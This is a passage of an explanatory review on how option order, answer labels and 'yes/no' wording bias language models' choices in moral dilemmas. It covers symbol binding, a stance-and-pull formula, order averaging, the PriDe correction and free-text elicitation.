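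On average, models answered "no" to both versions more often when given either of the two prompts that asked for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may start with a hasty "no" and then use its reasoning to justify it, whereas thinking about a moral principle first helps it apply the same judgment to both versions. To look into this, they added step-by-step reasoning to 517 cases in which a model had originally answered "no" to both. The answers became consistent in 270 cases, stayed "no" to both in 174 and changed to "yes" to both in 73.

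The models mentioned a moral principle or duty in 61 percent of the cases that became consistent, 62 percent of those that changed to "yes" to both, and 45 percent of those where the answers stayed the same. Mentioning a principle was therefore associated with changing answers, but not with becoming consistent rather than answering "yes" to both. The experiment didn't vary the tentative answer separately from the rest of the prompt, so the idea of a hasty "no" remains a reasonable guess.

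The larger models' advantage was more reliable than that of any prompt. In all three families, and with all five prompts in the table, the larger model answered "no" to both less often and gave more consistent answers. These 15 comparisons use the same dilemmas and the same six models, so they are weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments, but they show that the size difference does not depend on one prompt.

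A good prompt can matter more than a larger model. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 3 12B answered "no" to both in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 29.8 percent for the 27B model answering directly. But a prompt that helps a large model can make a small one worse. Stating a moral principle first reduced the rate from 11.0 to 1.4 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and raised it from 49.1 to 89.6 percent for the 8B model.

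## Is a smaller measured bias a weaker pull or a firmer preference?

A smaller measured bias can reflect a weaker pull toward a letter or a firmer preference for one option, and most comparisons by size don't show which. A larger model may change fewer answers after a swap because small models sometimes fail to connect a letter with the option it stands for, and so fall back on a habitual letter. Alternatively, the pull toward a letter may be just as strong in the larger model, but a firmer preference outweighs it.

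The two explanations predict different results on clear dilemmas. Suppose a small model answers A regardless of content in 30 percent of runs and follows the content in the rest. Its probability of choosing an option is then 0.30 higher when that option is labeled A than when it is labeled B, even if the choice is between slowing down and running over a pedestrian. If the pull toward A instead competes with a preference for one of the options, this difference should be largest on close dilemmas and almost disappear on clear ones.

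### Connecting a letter with an option

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls this ability symbol binding. In its example, GPT-3 chose A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and still chose A when pizza and French beans swapped places.

To compare models, they asked 100 science questions in all 24 orders of the four options and recorded how often each model chose its most frequent answer text. A model that always answers A scores 25 percent, because each text is labelled A in a quarter of the orders. (A model that picks at random would score about 35 percent, since one text usually gets more than its share by luck.)

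The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 178 billion parameters. GPT-2, the smallest, scored close to 25 percent, and so did Curie, the smaller of two instruction-tuned OpenAI models. Davinci, the larger one, had one of the two highest scores, which suggests that size helps. Further training also made a large difference, since Davinci was a further-trained version of GPT-3, and GPT-3 scored only about half as high at the same size. The largest model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, scored lower than GPT-3.

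Accuracy scores from the same research also point to a binding problem, since GPT-3 could apparently identify many answers that it could not report by letter. On the full set of 500 science questions, it got 41.4 percent right when it had to name a letter. When Robinson and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, it got up to 57.4 percent right, depending on how they adjusted the probabilities. The instruction-tuned Davinci model did better with letters, getting 77.4 percent right against 58.4 percent.

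Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the strong A-bias of small models on the census questions: the ability to answer lettered questions emerges only at sufficient scale. Their data cannot confirm this, because the census questions have no correct answer for a language model. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*. They trained models to associate each letter with the text of its option, and selection bias fell significantly. Better binding can therefore reduce the bias without an increase in model size.

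Weak binding may also explain a result from Oh and Demberg's check in which one outcome was harmless. Llama 2 7B usually chose that outcome when the cases were labeled with numbers, but did no better than chance when they were labeled with letters. It clearly preferred the harmless outcome but could not express that preference with a letter.

### Choosing first, finding the letter later

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that to answer a lettered question, a model has to find the right answer and then map it to its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for these two steps inside the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, mainly using 2,365 easy school science questions.

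As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers at each token. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the winning option from these numbers. A probe could do this right after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer".

They then reassigned the letters at random, kept the option texts in order, and reused the same probes. After the last option, the probes still identified the winning option's position but not its new letter, while just before the reply they identified the letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and then look up its letter. Wong and colleagues report that directly changing the internal numbers further supported this account.

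Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, and identified components called "Correct Letter Heads", which connect the end of the prompt with the correct letter. These components may represent a letter by its place in a sequence, for example B as the second item. If so, a model may have difficulty using B as the label of the first option.

If the model produces the letter in a separate step, a label bias could change the reply after the model has selected an option. The experiment did not trace the source of biased answers, so the probes do not show that this happens. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters could connect letters with options on easy questions, so a model of that size does not inevitably fail at binding.

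### How a firmer preference hides a pull

Huang describes the competition between a preference and a pull with one formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the stance, estimated from separate ratings of the two actions, and m is the pull, in the same units. The width, s, determines how gradually the model moves from rarely to nearly always choosing an action as its stance changes, so a small s means a decisive model. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. As before, p₊ and p₋ are the chances of choosing the reference action when the pull works for it and against it, respectively.

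In the case of the novel, suppose a model leans toward the lie with θ = 0.3 and has a pull of m = 0.2 toward label A. If s is 0.2, it chooses the lie with probability σ(2.5) = 0.92 when the lie is A and σ(0.5) = 0.62 when the lie is B, a gap of 0.30. If s is 0.05, the probabilities are σ(10), which is almost 1, and σ(2) = 0.88. The gap falls to 0.12, although m has not changed.

The result depends heavily on the dilemma. The table keeps m at 0.2 and changes only the stance.

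| Stance (θ) | Gap for a hesitant model (s = 0.2) | Gap for a decisive model (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | under 0.01 |

The decisive model follows the pull almost every time when its stance is weaker than the pull, and almost ignores the pull when its stance is clearly stronger. A study using only the two closest dilemmas would therefore find the decisive model about twice as biased as the hesitant one, while a study using only the two clearest would find it about a quarter as biased.

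A preference can also become firmer through a larger θ. For the hesitant model, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 halves the gap.

Two-option choices alone are not enough to distinguish these changes, because multiplying θ, m and s by the same number leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. A researcher also needs an independent measure of at least one of the three. Huang gets this measure from the ratings, so the estimates of m and s are only as reliable as the ratings.

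### What counts as an unchanged pull?

Zheng and colleagues had already used a similar idea to correct exam answers. They assumed that the probability a model gives a letter is proportional to its prior bias for that letter multiplied by the probability it would give the option's content without that bias. With two options, each label therefore multiplies the odds of choosing its option by a fixed factor, regardless of the option's content.

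In Huang's formula, that factor is e raised to the power m/s. In the example of the novel, m/s rises from 1 to 4 as the model becomes more decisive, so the factor rises from 2.7 to about 55. The pull is therefore unchanged in units of stance but much stronger in odds. If the factor had stayed at 2.7, the decisive model's gap at θ = 0.3 would have been under 0.01 rather than 0.12.

A claim that larger models have "the same pull" is therefore incomplete without a scale. There is little reason to expect the same pull on either scale, because Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern of selection bias across model sizes within a family, even when the models had the same training data, such as the first Llama at 7B, 13B, 30B and 65B.

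### Fits to frontier models

Huang fitted m and s for 23 configurations of ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with some models run at several levels of reasoning. Each configuration had its own fits for the pull toward an answer word and the pull toward a printed position, based on up to 18 dilemmas. The gaps were widest near a model's tie, the point where it favours neither action, and disappeared where it strongly favoured one. Decisiveness predicts this pattern, which a fixed habit of answering "no" would not produce.

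A small average bias can have several causes. Huang singles out three configurations whose average yes/no bias was close to zero. The table gives the answer-word fits for these configurations, where a negative m means a pull toward "no".

| Model and reasoning level | m | s | m/s | Dilemmas near the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, none | −0.03 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 17 of 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.06 | 0.05 | −1.19 | 3 of 18 |
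| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.71 | 7 of 18 |

Huang calls GPT-5.4-mini "genuinely robust" because almost all the dilemmas were close for it, so a pull should have shown up. But the margin of error for m runs from −0.12 to 0.09, so the pull could be as strong as the −0.11 fitted to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the supplement, Huang describes the result as a failure to detect a pull, not as proof that there is none.

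The result is also limited to one setting and two kinds of pull. With low reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini had a clear pull toward "yes" (m = 0.21). Even without reasoning, it had a verdict attachment of 0.22 when letters replaced "yes" and "no".

The fits suggest that Gemini 3 Flash is pulled toward "no" and toward whichever answer is printed first, so the two pulls partly cancel when "yes" comes first. The model also clearly favored one answer on most of the dilemmas, and even a strong pull has little effect in those cases. On a perfectly balanced dilemma, the fitted pull toward "no" would produce a gap of −0.53, compared with −0.05 for GPT-5.4-mini.

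However, the case for a hidden pull in Gemini depends on the scale. Its word pull is only −0.06 in units of stance. The pull looks large when divided by the very small s, but the margin of error for that ratio extends almost to zero. With only three dilemmas near the tie, a strong hidden pull is plausible but not well established.

Opus 5 was so decisive that the fit was inconclusive. The margin of error for its m/s runs from −3.53 to 0.15, which includes both a very strong pull toward "no" and a slight pull toward "yes".

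Models can also differ in the pull itself. Huang counted all 18 dilemmas as near the tie for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, and the count for GPT-5.4-mini was similar. Yet Sonnet's average word bias was −0.70, while GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.01. Sonnet's exact figure is uncertain because unusable replies left fewer than half of its matched sets of answers complete, but firmer preferences cannot explain a difference this large.

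Claude Haiku 4.5's average word bias shrank from −0.40 to −0.28 when the model reasoned before answering, with no change in parameter count. The fitted m shrank by 59 percent, from −0.42 to −0.17, but s shrank by a slightly larger proportion, from 0.38 to 0.14, so m/s barely moved, from −1.11 to −1.21. The pull became weaker in units of stance but not in odds. On a balanced dilemma, the fits imply a gap of about −0.5 with or without reasoning.

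### Decisiveness and random sampling

A large s could simply reflect randomness in sampling a model's answers. Huang set the temperature to 1 for every model, but s still ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, allowed a further check because their answer probabilities are available.

For each model, Huang compared the probabilities of the possible answers with how often the model actually gave them. If sampling works as expected, this comparison should give a temperature of 1. It gave 0.90 for Qwen and 1.00 for Nemotron. The fitted values of s were much lower, at 0.27 and 0.30, and fell by about half when the models reasoned at length, even though the sampling method had not changed. So in these two models, s apparently measures how sharply a stance turns into an answer, and it does not measure sampling randomness.

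Nemotron's results also suggest that firmer views may not always reduce the bias. Without reasoning, its ratings barely distinguished one dilemma from another. Reasoning spread the ratings out and brought them closer to those of other models, but the model's bias on two-option questions increased. A smaller s can increase the bias when many dilemmas remain close, though the experiment does not show that this was the cause. Because the two models are similar in size, their results do not show how m or s changes with parameter count.

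### Predicting the bias on new dilemmas

Huang tested the formula on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5, without reasoning. Huang made the predictions using only the model's ratings of the new dilemmas and the already fitted m and s, and recorded them before examining any of the new yes/no answers. The predicted average word bias was −0.44, and the observed average was −0.49. For position, the predicted value was −0.37 and the observed value was −0.32.

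The averages were close partly because errors on individual dilemmas cancelled out. The correlation between predicted and observed gaps was only 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have given a better prediction.

The new dilemmas were also about as close for the model as the old ones, so the test could not show whether the formula predicts a large change when a researcher moves from close dilemmas to clear ones. That part of the argument still depends mainly on the shape of the original results. The formula also makes assumptions that may not hold for every model, such as that a pull shifts the answer equally in both directions and that, without bias, a model with equal ratings for two actions would choose each half the time.

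### Choosing dilemmas for a size comparison

The choice of dilemmas can create a size trend if the larger model has firm preferences on most of them, or erase one if it has firm preferences on few. Oh and Demberg's driving scenarios include both cases. Under the plain swap, Llama 3.1 70B was far steadier than Llama 3 8B in choices between humans and pets, but hardly steadier in choices between fit and less fit people. A study using only the pet dilemmas would therefore have found a much larger improvement with size than one using only the fitness dilemmas.

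A firmer preference probably explains part of that contrast, but not why the 70B model still changed more than half its choices between humans and pets when only the labels were swapped. A modest pull should not have changed answers based on a strong preference, so the model may have had trouble matching the labels to the descriptions.

A dilemma that is close for one model may be clear for another, so giving every model the same dilemmas does not separate a weaker pull from a firmer preference. GPT-4.1 mini's answers to the OMIT dilemmas varied with the role it played, but those dilemmas may not be equally close for Llama at 8B and 70B. The 70B model's weaker lean toward "no" on OMIT could therefore reflect a weaker pull, firmer preferences, or both.

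A better comparison would measure each model's stance separately and plot its measured bias against that stance. If the bias persists on very clear dilemmas, that would point to a binding failure or a fixed habit, whereas a bias that appears only near the tie would point to a pull that competes with the model's preference. Researchers could then compare small and large models, each at its own tie, where the model prefers neither answer and, if the formula holds, the size of the measured bias depends only on m/s.

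## Does averaging over option orders remove the bias or hide it?

Averaging over option orders removes a small, consistent bias from a model's average answer. When the bias is large, the average falls close to an even split and hides most of the model's preference. In both cases, the average alone doesn't show how much the individual answers depended on the order.

Using a single option order can be worse than averaging, as the design of *GYROval* illustrates. Each of its scenarios offers two defensible actions, and a model's score is the share of its answers on one side of a value scale. That side was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a text-matching rule could identify it. The main test kept the options in a fixed order, so a model biased toward the second option would score higher whatever its values. The researchers fixed the order after finding no substantial order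 effects in a pilot, but the surviving records don't include the pilot's size or the models it used.

### The case for averaging

With two options, the researcher asks the question in both orders and averages how often the model chooses each option text. In the earlier example of a close call, the model chose honesty about the novel in 65 of 100 runs when it came first and 45 when it came second. The average is 55, which is honesty's share without any bias. The bias cancels because it adds ten runs in one order and subtracts ten in the other. If honesty had lost 20 runs in second place instead of ten, the average would have been 50.

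A question with four options has 24 possible orders. Zheng and colleagues describe cyclic permutation, which uses only the four rotations of the list, so each option appears once under each letter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) applies the same principle to models that grade answers by choosing a score from a list. Each score appears equally often in each position, which should cancel any preference for a position while preserving the effect of the scores' meaning.

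With a fixed number of model calls, varying the option order is usually more useful than repeating one order. Repeating an order makes the estimate for that order more precise but doesn't remove its bias. *GYROval* cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Three models with nearly the same average

The following invented models all choose the lie about half the time on average, for different reasons.

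| Model | Lie chosen when first (%) | Lie chosen when second (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Undecided, with no pull | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Prefers the lie, with a strong pull toward first place | 99.3 | 4.7 | 52 |

The third model has a preference of 1 for the lie and a pull of 4 toward the first option, both measured in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of a choice's probability to the alternative's, so an even split is 0. Without the pull, this model would choose the lie 73 percent of the time. Listing the lie first raises its log-odds to 5, a 99.3 percent chance, and listing it second lowers them to −3, a 4.7 percent chance.

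The average is misleading because probabilities can't go above 100 percent. Listing the lie first can raise its probability by only 26 points from 73 percent, while listing it second can lower it by 68. The next table keeps the preference at 1 and varies only the pull.

| Pull (log-odds) | Lie first (%) | Lie second (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| 0.2 | 76.9 | 69.0 | 72.9 |
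| 1 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 95.3 | 26.9 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 99.3 | 4.7 | 52.0 |

The error is negligible with a pull of 0.2, but with a pull of 4 the average shows almost nothing about how strong the preference is. It still shows the preference's direction, because it stays above 50 percent as long as the pull is equally strong in both orders.

Averaging can therefore distort comparisons by model size. If a small model and a larger one have the same preference, but the small model has a pull of 4 and the larger one a pull of 1, averaging gives the preferred option 52 percent in the small model and 69 percent in the larger one. A researcher who assumed that averaging had removed the bias would wrongly conclude that the larger model had a stronger preference.

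Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities solves the problem in this example. The mean of 5 and −3 is 1, which converts back to 73 percent. But the method needs good estimates of probabilities close to 0 and 100 percent. If the third model were run ten times in each order, then more than half the time it would choose the lie in every run where it came first and in none where it came second. The log-odds of those results are infinite and can't be averaged, and the plain average of the probabilities is exactly 50 percent.

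The log-odds method also assumes that the bias shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, which may be wrong for a model that has trouble connecting letters with options. Suppose a model answers A regardless of content in 30 percent of runs and chooses the lie in 90 percent of the rest. It chooses the lie in 93 percent of all runs when the lie is A and in 63 percent when it is B. The plain average is 78 percent and the log-odds average converts to 83 percent. Both fall short of 90 percent, so the right correction depends on how the bias arises.

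### What remained of the census answers

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over answer orders for their census questions. They used every possible order for questions with up to six answers and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more. For OpenAI's models, they used at most 50 orders because of the cost.

After averaging, base models of every size spread their answers almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but still weren't much like the American population's. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

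Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the averaged answers as tending toward "uniformly random survey responses". An even average could mean that the content had no influence on the answers, or that a strong bias toward one position or label masked that influence. On the normalised entropy scale, where 1 is an even split, the third model in the example would score 0.999 after averaging, although its preference without the bias would score 0.84. A small base model that gives nearly the same letter every time could also have a preference that the average barely shows.

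The hidden-preference explanation is less convincing for the larger base models. Their bias toward A was weaker, so averaging should have preserved more of any preference they had, yet their averages were also nearly even. The tuned models had about as much A-bias as the base models, but their averages varied more, which suggests that content influenced their answers more strongly. Since the researchers read the answers as letter probabilities, averaging the log-odds of the same answers would test the hidden-preference explanation more directly.

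A language model has no personal answers to census questions, but a base model could use what it has learned about people in general, such as that most have not given birth in the past year. An even split on that question shows that this knowledge had little effect on which answer letter the model chose. It is weaker evidence about whether the same model would favour honesty over a kind lie.

An even average can also make a model look more like people than it is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly split answers. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models' opinions were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. In those polls, these groups' answers were the most evenly split within the categories of income, ideology and religion. On a moral question such as assisted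 dying, a model whose answers average out to 50 percent would appear to represent a divided public, even if it always answered "A".

### Dividing out the pull

Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe, a method that needs less computation than averaging over option orders. It estimates how strongly a model favours each label, then divides that preference out. This relies on their assumption that the label bias multiplies the effect of the option's content.

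To estimate the prior, the researchers ask a small share of the questions, such as 5 percent, in several option orders and average each letter's log probability over those orders. Each option text appears equally often under each letter, so the content adds the same amount to every letter's average, and the remaining differences between letters reflect the prior.

For the third model, with the first option always labelled A, this calculation gives priors of 98.2 percent for A and 1.8 percent for B. When the lie is option A, the model assigns 99.3 percent to A and 0.7 percent to B. Dividing each probability by its prior and rescaling gives a probability of 73 percent for the lie, the same as averaging the log-odds.

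Zheng and colleagues need fewer calls because they reuse the prior. They estimate it for each question in the sample, average the estimates, and apply the average to the remaining questions, which they ask in only one order. For 1,000 questions with four options, this takes 1,150 calls with a 5 percent sample, compared with 4,000 for cyclic permutation and 24,000 for every order. The reduction is smaller for two-option dilemmas, from 2,000 calls to 1,050.

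Across 20 models, PriDe reduced selection bias more effectively than order averaging when compute was limited. The estimated prior changed little whether it was based on 2 or 20 percent of the questions. It also transferred reasonably well between subjects, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. Because PriDe doesn't need correct answers, researchers can estimate the prior directly from moral dilemmas instead of using one estimated from exam questions.

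PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, usually to the option it had originally ranked second. Cyclic permutation also changed confident answers and made the probabilities much more even. Zheng and colleagues suggest that averaging over orders moderates confidence in the way that consulting several experts does. But if a model strongly favors one position or label, averaging would also even out the probabilities without improving its judgment, because each option takes the favored place in turn.

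PriDe does not remove the part of the pull that differs between questions. Suppose the shared prior corresponds to a pull of 2, but the pull on the novel dilemma is 4. The corrected probability of the lie would be 95 percent if the researcher listed it first and 27 percent if second. Order averaging at least presents each dilemma in both orders. In PriDe's original form, the questions in the sample still receive the plain average, so a strong pull distorts their scores as before.

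The prior also combines label bias and position bias, because the letters stay in their usual order. PriDe can therefore reduce both without showing which one affected the answer. It also requires answer probabilities, which Zheng and colleagues had to approximate for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers. *GYROval* concludes that changing the option order is the only workable remedy for services that return only text.

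### Indifference or a defect?

A model that answers "A" in both orders may be using the letter as a placeholder because it favours neither option. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) defend this interpretation in *Utility Engineering*. They drew pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between them. They generally asked each question ten times in each order, combined the answers, and fitted a utility score to each outcome. A model that always answered "A" therefore counted as evenly split between the two outcomes.

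In the clearest example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. A model that ignored content would have kept answering "A", so GPT-4o was responding to the amount. Where models had no firm preference, GPT-4o usually leaned toward A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward B.

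Mazeika and colleagues also compared utility scores fitted with and without order averaging. The averaged scores were markedly better at predicting choices not used in the fitting. They call this strong evidence that always picking one letter is a learned way of expressing neutrality. With averaging, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models formed a cycle, in which a model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

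Both findings are also compatible with the order effect being a defect. A utility score has no term for option order, so removing an order effect should improve its predictions whether the effect expresses indifference or interferes with a preference. The car example fits either explanation too. A model biased toward "A" will usually answer "A" in both orders when the bias is stronger than its preference, so GPT-4o could have given the same answers while weakly preferring the car at $3,000.

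Testing more sums of money would help to decide between these explanations. Suppose a model answered "A" in both orders at $3,000 and again at $4,000. If it were exactly indifferent between the car and each sum, it should also be indifferent between the two sums, yet it would almost certainly choose $4,000 over $3,000. If the model answered "A" in both orders across a wide range of sums, that would therefore suggest either a bias toward "A" that overrides weak preferences or the lack of a settled way to compare cars with money. Averaging over the two orders would give 50 percent in all of these cases.

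The argument for calling order bias a defect is strongest when it leads a model to choose a worse option. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, studied comparisons like those made in hiring and university admissions. They sorted models' preferences into robust, fragile and indifferent, to distinguish harmless tie-breaking from distorted judgment, and found that order effects could lead models to select strictly inferior options. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models that screened résumés all chose the stronger of two significantly more often when it came second. When they chose from four résumés, they still picked the strongest most often, but how often depended on its position.

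A defender of the indifference view could reply that the model may rate two résumés equally even when the researchers consider one stronger. Having the model rate each résumé separately would help settle this. If it consistently rates one candidate higher but still picks the other because of the order, indifference can't explain the choice.

Much of the evidence suggests that order effects come from uncertainty and position bias together. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that a model's uncertainty causes order effects only in combination with a position bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of training methods, likewise reports that position bias in model judges is strongest when the answers they compare are close in quality. Uncertainty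 explains why order matters on some questions, but it doesn't explain why a model consistently chooses A, since an uncertain model could choose at random.

That choice has consequences even if it expresses indifference. Always picking the first of two equally good candidates would favour whoever the employer happened to list first, whereas picking at random would give each a fair chance. Someone who asks a model once about the novel also can't tell whether "A" is a placeholder or a considered recommendation to lie.

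Mazeika and colleagues add that order effects become rare in larger models. Their evidence is that larger models express more confident preferences after both orders are combined, but this could happen because their underlying preferences are stronger, even if their position bias is no weaker.

### A pull that no order swap reveals

Swapping the order of the options doesn't change which verdict "yes" expresses, because "yes", or the letter that stands for it, affirms the question in any position.

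Suppose a model is undecided about whether to tell the friend the truth about the novel, but has a verdict attachment of 0.20. When asked whether it approves of telling her the truth, it gives the affirmative answer 60 percent of the time in every order and with every assignment of letters. The average is 60 percent for honesty, and it looks reliable because the orders agree. When asked whether it opposes telling her the truth, the model again gives the affirmative answer 60 percent of the time, so the average is now only 40 percent for honesty.

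The researcher therefore has to reverse the question as well as the option order. Averaging over both questions gives 50 percent, which is correct for this model. If the answers are letters, the pull shows up as a gap between the results for the two questions. PriDe can't remove this pull, because a prior for the letter A contains no information about what A stands for.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

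Another approach is to avoid a fixed set of answers. Huang showed models a dilemma and its two courses of action and asked them to state a decision in free text, with no letters, scale or yes/no choice. A second model classified each decision as favouring one course or the other, or as making no clear commitment, and recorded refusals separately.

Few replies avoided the question by discussing both sides. Of 23,035 replies from 21 model configurations, judge models from two families both classified 97.5 percent as committing to a course of action. The two families agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies they both classified, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply committed to a course at all. Changing the order or labels of the judges' own options didn't reverse any verdict.

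This agreement shows that the judges could read the decisions reliably, but not that the decisions reflected the models' stances. Huang tested the second point by comparing the decisions with the ratings each model had given the two courses of action separately. The median correlation across configurations was 0.87. The free-text decisions correlated equally well with the stance estimated from balanced two-option questions, so averaging and free text gave similar rankings of the dilemmas.

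A shift that affects every dilemma equally doesn't change a correlation. If answering in free text made a model somewhat more cautious throughout, its answers could still correlate strongly with its ratings. Free text may also leave some order effects, since a prompt that describes two courses of action has to mention one first. Huang also notes that one of the two judge families came from the same provider as several of the tested models, and that only the author checked the hardest cases.

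Other comparisons between questionnaires and free text have found less agreement. *GYROval* reports that STONIC, a study of values in open-weight models, found a median rank correlation of only 0.04 between answers to a standard values questionnaire and free-text responses to situations. The two results don't conflict, because Huang compared different ways of answering the same dilemmas, while STONIC compared general statements about values with decisions in particular situations. But the high correlation in Huang's study may not extend to free-text responses to different questions.

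Models may also be less willing to choose a side under other instructions. Of six free-text GPT-4 answers checked for CDEval, a benchmark of cultural values, five were balanced and showed no preference. A forced-choice format would have recorded each of those five as a preference for one side.

### What to publish beside an average

The most useful addition to an averaged score is the result for each option order, which distinguishes an undecided model from one that always picks the first option. Other researchers can then average the log-odds or try another correction. They also need the temperature and the number of runs, since a score of 100 percent in one order is weaker evidence after ten runs than after a thousand.

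For questions without a correct answer, *GYROval* recommends reporting how often the model chooses each position across both orders, how often its choice changes when the options are swapped, and how consistently it chooses a position. The change rate is misleading on its own because random sampling also changes answers. The share of first-option answers would be 50 percent for the undecided model, 100 percent for the one that always picks the first option, and 97 percent for the third model. Telling the third model apart from a model with no preference therefore requires precise results for each order or a separate measure of its stance.

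Huang recommends publishing the spread across question forms alongside any score, and using neutral labels with reversed questions where verdict attachment is a concern. Free-text studies should also report noncommittal replies, because forcing them into one of two categories would record preferences that the replies don't contain.

The amount of reasoning also matters, and the requested effort setting does not reliably indicate it. In Huang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5 percent of calls that requested low effort. A study should therefore report how much reasoning the model actually used.
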